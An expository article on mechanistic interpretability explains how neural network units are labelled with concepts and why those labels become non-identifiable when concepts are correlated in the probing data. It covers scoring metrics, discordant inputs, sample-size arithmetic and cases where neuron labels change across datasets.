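# Non-identifiable explanations of neural network units when concepts are correlated in the probing data

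## How a unit is given a concept as its explanation

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through successive layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, from which the next layer computes its own. Developers design the training procedure but do not choose what these numbers represent, so the parts of a trained network have no labels. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply them. In a typical result, they find that some part of an image network is active on pictures of dogs and give "dog" as the explanation of that part.

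The concept assigned to a unit depends on a set of test inputs, and the same set can support several concepts. If dogs and grass appear only together in the test images, the unit may respond to either one, and further study of those images will not show which. The explanation is then non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence fits more than one candidate concept.

### Units and concepts

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for anything inside a network that yields one number per input. A unit is often a single neuron, but it can also be a direction in activation space, whose value is a weighted sum of many neurons' activations, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few components chosen from many thousands. Image networks often apply one detector at every position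 in the picture, which produces a grid of numbers, so researchers take the grid's average or maximum to get a single value.

Researchers began studying units other than single neurons largely because many neurons activate on unrelated things. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports a neuron in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, that activates strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals. Anyone who looked only at the images that activate it most would have labeled it "skiing" and missed its response to dog-like animals.

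A concept is usually a short phrase, such as "shiny blue feather". Because a phrase is not a mathematical object, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, represent a concept as a function c(x) that returns the probability that the concept is present in an input x. In the simplest case, the value is either 0 or 1. The labels can come from human annotators or from a model that rates how well a caption fits an image. Oikarinen and Weng used such a model to label concepts for which they had no annotations.

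If we treat a concept as a function, two phrases name different concepts when their labels differ on any possible input, however rare. A finite set of test inputs may well not include that input. This definition is narrower than the one in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), which defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information. A network might have such a unit that people lack words for. Nobody could write labels for it, so the methods below cannot find it.

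### The standard procedure

Researchers usually assign a concept to a unit in three steps. They run the network on a set of inputs, the probing data, and record the unit's activation on each. They then take a list of candidate concepts and obtain each concept's labels on the same inputs. Finally, they score how well each concept's labels match the activations and keep the concept with the highest score. Yan and colleagues write the unit as f, the list of concepts as C and the probing data as D, so the explanation is the concept c in C that maximises the score sim(f, c; D).

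This procedure has been described as the reverse of machine learning, because it searches for a human label that matches part of a network, whereas training searches for a network that matches a human label. It always returns an answer, so if the right concept is missing from the list of candidates, it returns the nearest one on the list.

With language models, the candidate explanation is often a free-form sentence instead of an entry on a list. A second model, the simulator, uses the sentence to predict the unit's activation on new text. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for explaining neurons with several roles, scores the sentence by the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. This is the same kind of comparison as before, with the simulator's predictions in place of concept labels.

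Probing starts with a concept and looks for where the network represents it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this approach, which identifies components for given roles, from one that identifies the roles of given components. To find where a language model represents sentiment, for example, a researcher labels a set of sentences as positive or negative, records a layer's activations h on each, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from h. If the probe is linear, its prediction depends only on a weighted sum, w·h + b. The weights w define a direction in activation space, so the trained probe is itself a unit, named after the concept it was trained to predict. That name can be wrong in the same ways as a neuron's.

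### Three scores and a neuron for pets

Many scores first reduce the activations to two values, counting the unit as "active" on the inputs where its activation is highest, say the top 5%, and as inactive on the rest. Oikarinen and colleagues then define three common scores as follows.

- Recall is the share of the inputs on which the unit is active that have the concept.
- Precision is the share of the inputs with the concept on which the unit is active.
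- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these holds.

The first two names are ambiguous because they depend on which variable is treated as the prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity. Others treat the unit as a classifier for the concept, which swaps the two names. Yan and colleagues follow this second convention, although the same three people wrote both papers.

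In a toy example, the probing data are six photographs: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active only on the first three, so the right name for it is "pet".

| Concept | Labels on the six photographs | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| cat | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| pet | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
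| animal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3/3 | 3/6 | 3/6 |

"Animal" has the same perfect recall as "pet", because recall is calculated only from the photographs on which the unit is active. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision, which leaves out photographs that activate the unit but don't show the concept. Only IoU ranks "pet" above all the other concepts.

The weakness of recall matters in practice. Perhaps the most common way to check a neuron's name is to show people the images that activate it most and ask whether the name fits, and Oikarinen and colleagues show that this check measures only recall. The check also covers very little of what a neuron does. When Oikarinen and Weng switched off ResNet-50's neurons one at a time, the 0.2% of images with the highest activations accounted for an average of about 1.5% of a neuron's total effect on the network's performance.

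### Which scores pass the sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues generalised the pets example into a test of the scoring formulas, or metrics. Their framework, NeuronEval, is based on the observation that evaluations which look very different all compute a score from two lists of numbers, the unit's activations and the concept's labels on the same probing data. Nineteen earlier methods fit this description, whether the labels came from paid raters, an annotated dataset or a language model. One can therefore vary the metric while holding everything else fixed.

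Oikarinen and colleagues ran two checks on 18 metrics, using units whose correct concept is known. The Missing Labels Test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a name that is too narrow ("black cat" for a unit that is active on all cats). The Extra Labels Test adds positive labels at random until the concept has about twice as many as before, which imitates a name that is too broad. A sound metric should give the altered labels a lower score. A metric passed if its score dropped noticeably for more than 90% of the units in each test, both on real units from image and language models and on simulated units that matched their concept perfectly.

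Five metrics passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. The F1-score and IoU always rank candidates in the same order, so in practice there are four to choose from. AUROC, a standard measure for probes, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one. It failed one check when the unit was treated as the prediction and the other when the concept was.

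Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a concept is present in one input in a thousand and a unit matches it exactly. Doubling the positive labels at random adds one wrong label per thousand inputs, which lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.999 but lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5. This situation is common because many units are active on very few inputs, and sparse autoencoder features are designed to be. The results of the checks are also consistent with a more direct test, in which Oikarinen and colleagues scored right and wrong names for units with known functions. Correlation was best at ranking the right names first, and recall was among the weaker metrics.

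### Why a good metric is not enough

A reliable metric must pass the two checks, but Oikarinen and colleagues do not claim that passing them is enough. A small change to the pets example shows a problem they leave unsolved. Suppose the two dogs and the cat were photographed in living rooms, and the bear, the monkey and the flamingo outdoors. If we add "photographed indoors" to the list of concepts, its labels are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, the same as those of "pet". Recall, precision and IoU are then all 1 for both concepts.

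In NeuronEval, a score depends only on the activations and the labels. The two concepts have identical labels here, so any metric would give them the same score. The concepts are therefore aliased on this data. A photograph of a dog on a beach or of an empty kitchen would separate them, but the six photographs include neither.

Oikarinen and colleagues class spurious correlations as a case of the name being too broad, in which all the strongly activating inputs share a concept but other inputs with that concept leave the unit inactive. The Extra Labels Test is meant to catch this. It works when the probing data contain such inputs, such as an empty kitchen. When the two concepts always occur together in the data, the metric cannot distinguish them.

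Collecting more data of the same kind does not help either. Yan and colleagues prove that, for a finite list of concepts and independently drawn inputs, the concept with the best score on the probing data scores close to the best on the whole population those inputs come from. When the score is accuracy, with 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, their bound puts the chosen concept within about 0.05 of the best one. This limits sampling error, but if pets and indoor scenes coincide in the population, both concepts tie for the best score and the theorem holds whichever is chosen. Their motivating example has the same problem. Developers attribute a model's pneumonia prediction from chest X-rays to a neuron for "lung opacity", when the neuron actually tracks markings specific to a hospital.

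### Three things a name can mean

"This unit represents sentiment" can be three different claims, and people often slide from one to another without noticing. They need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the concept can be decoded from the unit, meaning that the label can be predicted from the activation. Accurate prediction on held-out inputs is enough to establish this, but it is little evidence of what the unit measures. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) demonstrates this with restaurant reviews. Let T be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if not, and let N be the same for the food. Suppose one unit has activation T and another has activation T + 0.5N. The second unit takes the values 1 and 1.5 on reviews that praise the service, and 0 and 0.5 on the rest. Both units rank every review that praises the service above every review that doesn't, so both have a perfect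 AUROC of 1 for T. However, only the second unit's activation changes when N changes and T stays fixed. Similarly, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that a probe for grammatical category may succeed because the activations carry the identity of each word, and word identity predicts the category.

A stronger claim is that the unit responds to the concept. Supporting it requires inputs in which the concept changes but the concepts that usually occur with it do not. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the images that activate a unit most strongly are a poor substitute. For one neuron in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, such images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". In a separate verification step, the coat activated the neuron at a rate of 0.98 and the beards at 0.26. This is good reason to reject the beards but weaker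 reason to accept the coat, since images of curly coats tend to show dogs too.

The third claim is that the network uses the unit's information about the concept when it produces its output. Testing this requires changing the activation inside the network and checking whether the output changes as expected from the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. They distinguish input-based explanations, which describe how inputs determine the unit's activation, from output-based explanations, which describe how the activation affects the output. Their scores cover only input-based explanations.

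A probe can accurately decode a concept from activations that the network does not use to produce its answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count shapes and examined the activations at the shapes' positions. In the final layers, a probe could decode the count from these activations with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing them with activations from an image with a different count left the network's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but the same kind of replacement could change the network's answer from 1 to 2.

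The split is less clean in language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a truthfulness probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse autoencoder features. When they removed features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's own true-or-false answer, the answer flipped on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped the answer on 6% of statements, compared with 1% for random features. The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the model's answer, but they mostly affected the probe's reading.

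For reasons like these, Sharkey and colleagues recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses about what a network uses, and Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for something that both predicts a concept and influences behaviour associated with it. But intervening on a unit does not by itself establish which concept it detects. Suppose the network with the pets unit is meant to identify household photographs, and switching the unit off makes it get the first three pictures wrong. This shows that the unit matters to the network, but not whether it matters as a detector of pets or of rooms.

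## When the data cannot tell two concepts apart

A photograph of a dog on a beach might settle whether the pets unit detects pets or rooms, but a better score would not. A researcher can work out fairly exactly how many such photographs are needed, and of what kinds, mostly with a few lines of arithmetic.

### Identifiability and equivalence classes

Statisticians and economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1930s. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, describe it using three elements: a set of possible states of the world, a rule for what we would observe in each state, and a rule for the value that the quantity of interest takes in each state. The quantity is identifiable from an observation if it has the same value in every state that would produce that observation. If it has several values across those states, the data cannot rule out any of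 them, and Basse and Bojinov call the set of these values the identification region.

For a unit, the possible states are the candidate explanations, which are functions from inputs to labels. We observe the unit's activations on the probing data and want to know the function. The identification region is the set of explanations that would have produced those activations. Interpretability researchers usually call this set an equivalence class, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define in *Position* as the hypotheses that are indistinguishable given the available interactions with the model. An explanation is identifiable when it is the only member of its class.

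The class depends on what the researcher has done as well as on the network. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up does not distinguish them, but bringing a magnet near does. Their example from language models is sentiment and topic. A sparse shift autoencoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of inputs, provably recovers the concepts that vary between the members of the pairs. But if sentiment and topic always change together, it recovers something that corresponds to neither of them separately.

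Two concepts are "aliased" if their labels agree on every input. The term comes from the design of experiments, where a researcher who tries only some combinations of treatments may be unable to separate their effects. An input is "discordant" if two concepts have different labels on it, so aliased concepts are those with no discordant inputs.

Assumptions can also shrink the class. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), a study of when interpretability methods recover known concepts, notes that smaller classes generally require stronger assumptions. For example, someone might assume that a network trained to recognise animals has no units for rooms, which leaves "pet" as the only candidate. Basse and Bojinov distinguish assumptions that some observation could refute from those that no observation could. The six photographs would have produced the same activations if the assumption about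 rooms were false, so here it is of the second kind, and the name "pet" rests entirely on it.

Leaving out awkward test inputs does not help tell the concepts apart either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats explanations as statistical estimates and calls a task identifiable when exactly one candidate has the lowest expected error. If some candidate fits exactly, removing test inputs can only keep or enlarge the set of exact fits.

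### All the evidence is in the discordant inputs

Take two binary concepts, A and B, and a unit whose activations we have reduced to 1 (active) or 0 (inactive). Let d be the share of inputs that are discordant, meaning that exactly one of the two concepts is present.

On the other inputs the two concepts have the same label, so the unit matches both or neither. Let s be the share of these inputs on which it matches both. On a discordant input one concept has label 1 and the other 0, and since the unit also has only two possible values, it must match exactly one of them. Let q be the share of discordant inputs on which it matches A. Then:

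- accuracy of A = (1 − d)s + dq
- accuracy of B = (1 − d)s + d(1 − q)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the term with s and leaves d(2q − 1). The inputs on which A and B agree can show that both concepts are good explanations or that both are poor ones, but they don't help us choose between the two.

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs. The concepts differ on 100 of them (d = 0.01), and the unit follows A on 90 of those and B on 10 (q = 0.9). The accuracy gap is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. If the unit matches both concepts on 95% of the remaining inputs, A scores 94.95% and B scores 94.15%. Most people would call these scores a tie, even though the unit follows A on 90% of the inputs where the concepts differ.

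Other scores can separate near-aliases more widely than accuracy does. Suppose A and B are each present in 550 of the 10,000 inputs, 500 of which they share. The unit is active on all the shared inputs, on 45 of the 50 with A alone, on 5 of the 50 with B alone, and on nothing else. The accuracies are 0.999 for A and 0.991 for B, again 0.008 apart. The IoU is 545/555, or 0.98, for A and 505/595, or 0.85, for B. The gap is wider because IoU leaves out the 9,400 inputs on which both concepts are absent and the unit is inactive, so the 100 inputs on which the concepts differ make up a larger share of those it counts.

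People more often use correlation to describe how close two concepts are, but it is an unreliable guide to d. If each concept is present in half of the inputs and d is 0.01, their correlation is 0.98. If each is present in only 1% of the inputs, the same d gives a correlation of about 0.5. Counting the discordant inputs directly is safer.

### Two aliased concepts leave four explanations

If A and B are aliased and the unit matches them perfectly, the unit might follow A, follow B, be active only when both are present, or be active whenever at least one is.

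To see why there are exactly four possibilities, consider what a rule combining two binary concepts has to specify. There are four combinations of labels (neither, A alone, B alone, both), and the rule needs an output for each. Aliased data contain only "neither" and "both", and the unit's activations fix the outputs there at 0 and 1. The other two outputs are free, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 rules. In the pets example, they look like this:

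| Explanation | Pet indoors | No pet, outdoors | Pet outdoors | No pet, indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| indoors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| pet and indoors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pet or indoors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two columns, which are all the data contain, are the same in every row.

The number of rules that fit the data grows very quickly with the number of aliased concepts. With k such concepts there are 2^k combinations of labels, and the data fix a rule's output for only two of them, so 2^(2^k − 2) rules fit. That is 64 for three concepts and 16,384 for four. Many are contrived, such as "A, unless C is present without B", and a preference for simple explanations would rule them out. It would not separate "pet" from "indoors", which are equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar case, in which a symmetry of the model exchanges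 the two smallest explanations, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rank them equally.

The table also shows why both kinds of discordant input are necessary. Suppose the researcher adds a picture of a dog on a beach and the unit is active. This rules out "indoors" and "pet and indoors", but "pet or indoors" is still possible, and only a picture such as an empty kitchen can exclude it. If the unit is inactive on the beach picture, the researcher still needs the kitchen picture to separate "indoors" from "pet and indoors". With three aliased concepts, six combinations are missing from the data. Testing each one halves the number of surviving rules, so the researcher needs all six to reduce the 64 possible rules to one.

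This explains why "pet" and "indoors" can still tie after a researcher adds 50 pets outdoors and 50 rooms without pets, even though the concepts are no longer aliased. One possible reason is that the unit detects a combination of the two. A unit for "pet and indoors" is inactive on all hundred new pictures, so it matches "indoors" on the first fifty and "pet" on the second fifty, and q is exactly one half. A unit for "pet or indoors" is active on all hundred and has the same q. A unit that responds to the pictures at random also has this q on average. The three units can be distinguished by looking at the two kinds of picture separately. The "and" unit is active on none of either kind, the "or" unit on all of both, and the random unit on about half of each.

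When the two kinds are unequal in number, as they usually are in natural data, a single pooled figure can mislead more seriously. Suppose the hundred discordant pictures are 90 pets outdoors and 10 empty rooms. A unit for "pet or indoors" is active on all of them, so it matches "pet" on 90 and "indoors" on 10. This gives q = 0.9, the same value that looked like strong evidence for A in the worked example. To claim that a unit follows only A, one needs to measure its activation rate separately on inputs with only A, where it should be high, and on inputs with only B, where it should be low.

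### How many inputs are enough

The generalization theorem of Yan and colleagues puts a number on sampling error. For accuracy, with a list C of concepts, n independently drawn inputs and a permitted failure probability δ, every concept's measured accuracy lies within

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

of its accuracy in the population, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, to each concept in turn, and allots each concept an equal part of the failure probability. With 1,000 concepts, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 inputs, r is about 0.023.

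The measured score may be too high by r for the chosen concept and too low by r for the best one, so the theorem guarantees only that the chosen concept's true score is within 2r, or 0.046, of the best concept's. A gap of 0.008 is far smaller than that margin. Reducing 2r to 0.008 requires increasing n to about 331,000.

That figure greatly overstates how much data the comparison requires. The bound covers any list of concepts, and Yan and colleagues note as a limitation that it ignores relations between them. Those relations matter a lot for near-aliases such as A and B, which have the same label on 99% of the inputs. An unlucky draw of those inputs shifts both scores by the same amount and doesn't change the difference between them. In the worked example, the standard error of the difference is about 0.001, so the observed gap is eight standard errors from zero.

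Medical statisticians analyse paired outcomes in the same way, with McNemar's test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) illustrates it with 161 cancer patients, whose doctors recorded their response to treatment before and after a further round of therapy. The standard versions of the test use only the 22 patients whose status changed. For concepts, each input gives a pair of outcomes (whether A's label matched the unit, and whether B's did), and the discordant inputs correspond to those 22 patients. If neither concept had an advantage, the unit would follow each on about half of the discordant inputs.

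Suppose a researcher finds only ten discordant inputs and the unit follows A on nine. At d = 0.01, a random sample of 1,000 inputs contains ten on average, and a photographer could produce ten in an afternoon. The chance that a fair coin lands heads at least nine times in ten is (10 + 1)/1,024, or about 0.011. Doubling this gives a two-sided p-value of 0.021. Fagerland and colleagues consider this exact version of the test too cautious and recommend the mid-p correction, which lowers the p-value to 0.012. In the full example, where the unit follows A on 90 of 100, the one-sided probability is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

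The comparison with 331,000 is not entirely fair, because the theorem covers a thousand concepts at once, while the coin calculation covers two chosen beforehand. Testing A against each of 999 rivals requires a stricter threshold, roughly 0.05/999 per test. Fifteen discordant inputs per rival would meet it if the unit followed A on all fifteen, but following A on nine out of ten would not. A researcher who used the same data to pick A should require even stronger evidence.

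The choice of score also matters. Yan and colleagues show that the bound for IoU depends on the number of inputs on which the unit is active or the concept is present, not on the size of the whole dataset. In their simulations, accuracy converged fastest as inputs were added. But in the example with rare concepts, the gap is only 0.008 in accuracy, compared with 0.13 in IoU, and with IoU their bound guarantees the right choice with about 22,000 inputs. AUROC does much worse when concepts are rare. For a concept present in one input in a thousand, with 10,000 inputs and the same list of 1,000 concepts, the bound is about 0.73, which is wider than the 0.5 between chance and a perfect score.

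All of this requires d to be greater than zero. At d = 0, the gap d(2q − 1) is zero for any n, and q is undefined. The economist Tjalling Koopmans made this distinction in 1949, in a passage that Basse and Bojinov quote, between problems that come from the variability of finite samples and limits that remain "even from an infinite number of observations".

Even if d is zero in the sample, it may not be zero in the population. If 10,000 random inputs include no discordant ones, a researcher can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs in the population are discordant, but cannot rule them out. More data of the same kind might eventually include some, but if one input in 10,000 is discordant, it takes 100,000 inputs to get ten on average. Different concepts by definition differ on some possible input, so a complete set of inputs would identify a unit's concept,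 though not always the algorithm that the whole network runs.

### Concepts that come in degrees

Many concepts have graded labels, such as the probability that a picture contains a dog. Counting discordant inputs does not work directly for these labels, because two graded concepts differ at least slightly on almost every input. The theory of linear regression covers this case.

Oikarinen and Weng explain a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as w₁ × dog + w₂ × pet, and choose the weights that best predict its activation. Suppose the dogs and the pets in the probing data are the same animals, so the two concepts have equal values on every picture, and the activation is always three times that value. The weights (3, 0), (0, 3), (1.5, 1.5) and (10, −7) all fit perfectly, because the data determine only the sum of the weights. The equivalence class, which had four members for binary labels,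 is now the whole line w₁ + w₂ = 3.

Statisticians call this perfect collinearity. When the collinearity is only approximate, the regression has a unique best solution, as *multiColl* (2019), a guide to software for detecting the problem, points out. But *What can be estimated?* (2019) distinguishes identifiability from estimability, meaning whether one can estimate the quantity stably. Near-aliased concepts are identifiable because an infinite sample would determine their weights. In a dataset of ordinary size, however, small changes in the data can change the estimated weights so much that they are close to worthless.

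Collinearity multiplies the variance of a concept's estimated weight by 1/(1 − R²), the variance inflation factor, where R² is the share of that concept's variance that the other concepts account for. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) stresses that collinearity alone can make the variance diverge, even in a large dataset. This happens as R² approaches 1. At any fixed value below 1, more data still reduces the variance, but the amount required may be impractical.

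For two binary concepts that are each present in half of the inputs, the inflation factor is 1/(4d(1 − d)), so it depends only on d, the fraction of inputs that are discordant. At d = 0.01 the factor is about 25, so 10,000 inputs determine the weights about as precisely as 400 inputs would if the concepts were uncorrelated.

Researchers usually want short explanations, so they add a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The most common one, the lasso, penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. This does little to separate aliased concepts, because (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) all have a penalty of 3. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), which studies the reverse problem of choosing neurons to predict a concept, cites the classic result that the lasso selects arbitrarily from groups of correlated variables. It concludes that sparse probes on correlated activations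 should produce non-unique selections. A penalty on the squared weights is lowest when aliased concepts share the weight equally. This gives a unique answer, but one that comes from the penalty and would be the same whichever concept the neuron followed.

Oikarinen and Weng's method uses both penalties, with nearly all the weight on the lasso term. They found it hard to get stable explanations with about five concepts this way, so they added a second step that builds the explanation one concept at a time and stops when another concept no longer improves the fit enough. If "dog" and "pet" were exact aliases, adding the second after the first would not improve the fit. The finished explanation would name only one of them, and a reader could not tell that the other fit equally well. The final check would not reveal this either, because Oikarinen and Weng evaluate explanations on inputs held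 out from the same dataset, and concepts that coincide throughout the dataset also coincide in the held-out part.

### Similar problems with different remedies

A name can also be wrong or doubtful for other reasons, which call for different remedies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes non-identifiability from other problems, including estimation error and cases where even the best candidate fits poorly.

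Estimation error includes ordinary sampling noise. The paper takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people, because the researchers had run many tests without correcting for their number. It reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model, with randomly set weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in the activations correlate with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level. Correcting for the number of tests removes such findings, and testing on a fresh sample usually does too, but neither check rules out aliased concepts.

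Resampling can even make an aliased name look especially stable. Many programs break ties by taking the first entry on the list, so if "pet" is listed above "indoors", they return "pet" from every resampled dataset. Yan and colleagues' resampling method returns a set of candidate names, but its guarantee assumes that the right concept beats every other by a fixed margin, which rules out aliases.

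A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is also a different case, although it can be described with the same wording, "A or B". For example, the ResNet-50 neuron that responds to both snow and dog-like animals has an explanation from Oikarinen and Weng that begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The data include skiers without dogs and dogs without snow, and the neuron is active on both, so "either" is an observed result. When concepts are aliased, "either" is one of four untested possibilities.

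Careless or vague labels do the most damage when concepts are nearly aliased. With d = 0.01 and q = 0.9 as before, a unit that matches both concepts on all the other inputs gives A an accuracy of 0.999 and B an accuracy of 0.991. If annotators mislabel 1% of the inputs for A and none for B, perhaps because A is harder to judge, A's measured accuracy falls to 0.989 and B scores higher. If they instead mislabel 1% of the inputs for each concept, independently, A still scores higher, but about two thirds of the apparently discordant inputs are labeling errors. More inputs with labels of the same quality would not correct the first result. Someone has to recheck the labels, starting with the discordant inputs, because only those affect the choice between A and B.

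Finally, the right concept may be missing from the list. This is often easy to notice because every score is low. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared the neurons of sparse autoencoders with a list of spelling concepts (letters, prefixes, and forms such as a capital first letter) and found that 89% of the neurons matched none of them. Explaining those neurons requires a longer list, and discordant inputs for the concepts already on it would not help.

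A missing concept is harder to notice when it is an alias of one on the list. In the chest X-ray example of Yan and colleagues, the neuron tracks one hospital's markings. Suppose most of the patients with opaque lungs came from that hospital, and the list included "lung opacity" but not the markings. "Lung opacity" would then score highly and no other concept would score close to it, because a tie can appear only between concepts on the list.

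## Neuron labels and concept directions that change with the dataset

Concepts that occur together in one dataset may occur separately in another. If a unit's label depends on such a correlation, the label should change when researchers replace the probing data but keep the network the same. Several groups have tested this and found that the labels often change.

### Two methods that made naming routine

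*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming of neurons in image networks. The researchers merged several annotated image collections into one dataset, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts and labels most of them pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they took the 0.5% of image positions with the highest activations and computed the intersection over union (IoU) between those positions and each concept's pixels. They named the neuron after the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU exceeded 0.04, a low threshold that several concepts can pass for the same neuron.

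Bau and colleagues warned that a neuron will score badly if its concept is missing from Broden. A different problem appears in one of their examples, where the method labeled a neuron "crosswalk" but a person had labeled it "horizontal lines". Crosswalks are made of parallel stripes, so both labels fit a street scene, and choosing between them requires images of stripes that aren't on a road.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues started from the concept instead. A user trains a linear probe to separate images with stripes from images without, and the probe's direction is called a concept activation vector. To test whether the network's score for "zebra" depends on stripes, they check for each image whether a small step along the vector raises that score. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it does. They concluded that the vectors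 correspond to their intended concepts. But if most of the striped images also show grass, the probe can use the grass to separate the two sets.

### One BERT neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences through BERT and recorded the 768 numbers that represent each sentence as a whole in the final layer. The sentences came from four corpora: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

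On Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Anyone using only one of these corpora would have found a clear and consistent label for the neuron.

To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in 87 sets of ten sentences. They did not know whether a set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or randomly drawn sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 neuron sets, 27 of the 33 random-direction sets and only 4 of the 29 randomly drawn sets. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they depended on the corpus. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the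 four corpora.

Bolukbasi and colleagues say this happens mainly because the four corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space and similar sentences lie close together. Within one corpus, the far end of almost any direction therefore holds a cluster of similar sentences, and annotators name whatever those sentences have in common. This also explains why random directions looked as meaningful as neurons.

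Some of these names might have failed even on the same corpus, because each was based on only ten top sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran an analysis that used every sentence. They divided each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any single corpus, it did for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora, so some trends persisted across corpora but most did not.

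An obvious response is to mix the corpora. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies neurons that promote a particular next word, used text from The Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. The top examples for its neurons came from at least two of these datasets, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly only in one kind of text. Mixing helps to the extent that it adds inputs where one concept appears without the other, and two concepts can occur together in every part of a varied collection.

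### Pool tables that turn into horses

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), ran a similar test on images. They explained one network, a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, using two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), separately as the probing data.

Network Dissection labeled 123 neurons on both ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 of them received very different labels on the two datasets. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal. A longer version of the paper, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), lists all 123 neurons and reports 69 such cases rather than 60.

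These neurons may each respond to two concepts. The longer version reports that only 7 of the 69 exceed the 0.04 IoU threshold for both, but this test can miss neurons that do respond to both. Network Dissection treats 0.5% of positions as active, so a concept that covers less than about 0.02% of positions cannot reach an IoU of 0.04, even if the neuron covers every instance. If ADE20k contains few horses, "horse" will score badly there whatever the neuron detects. The winning scores are also low. Neuron 239 has an IoU of 0.069 for "pool table" and 0.171 for "horse", so neither label describes it well. Many of the label changes probably come from picking the best of several poor fits, rather than from near-aliases that fit equally well.

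Explanations of the network's outputs also changed with the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the network's chosen scene from the concepts in the image. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard on ADE20k, but plaything and road on Pascal. "Dog" helped explain "corn field" on Pascal but not on ADE20k, perhaps because dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

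They also trained concept vectors for 32 concepts on each dataset. The vectors were good at separating images with the concept from images without it, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a layer of this size (512 numbers) typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 or −0.04, so the vectors were barely more alike than random ones. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that training on another dataset will give the same direction. The two vectors may still track the same concept, because very different weights can give nearly the same predictions when neurons are correlated with each other.

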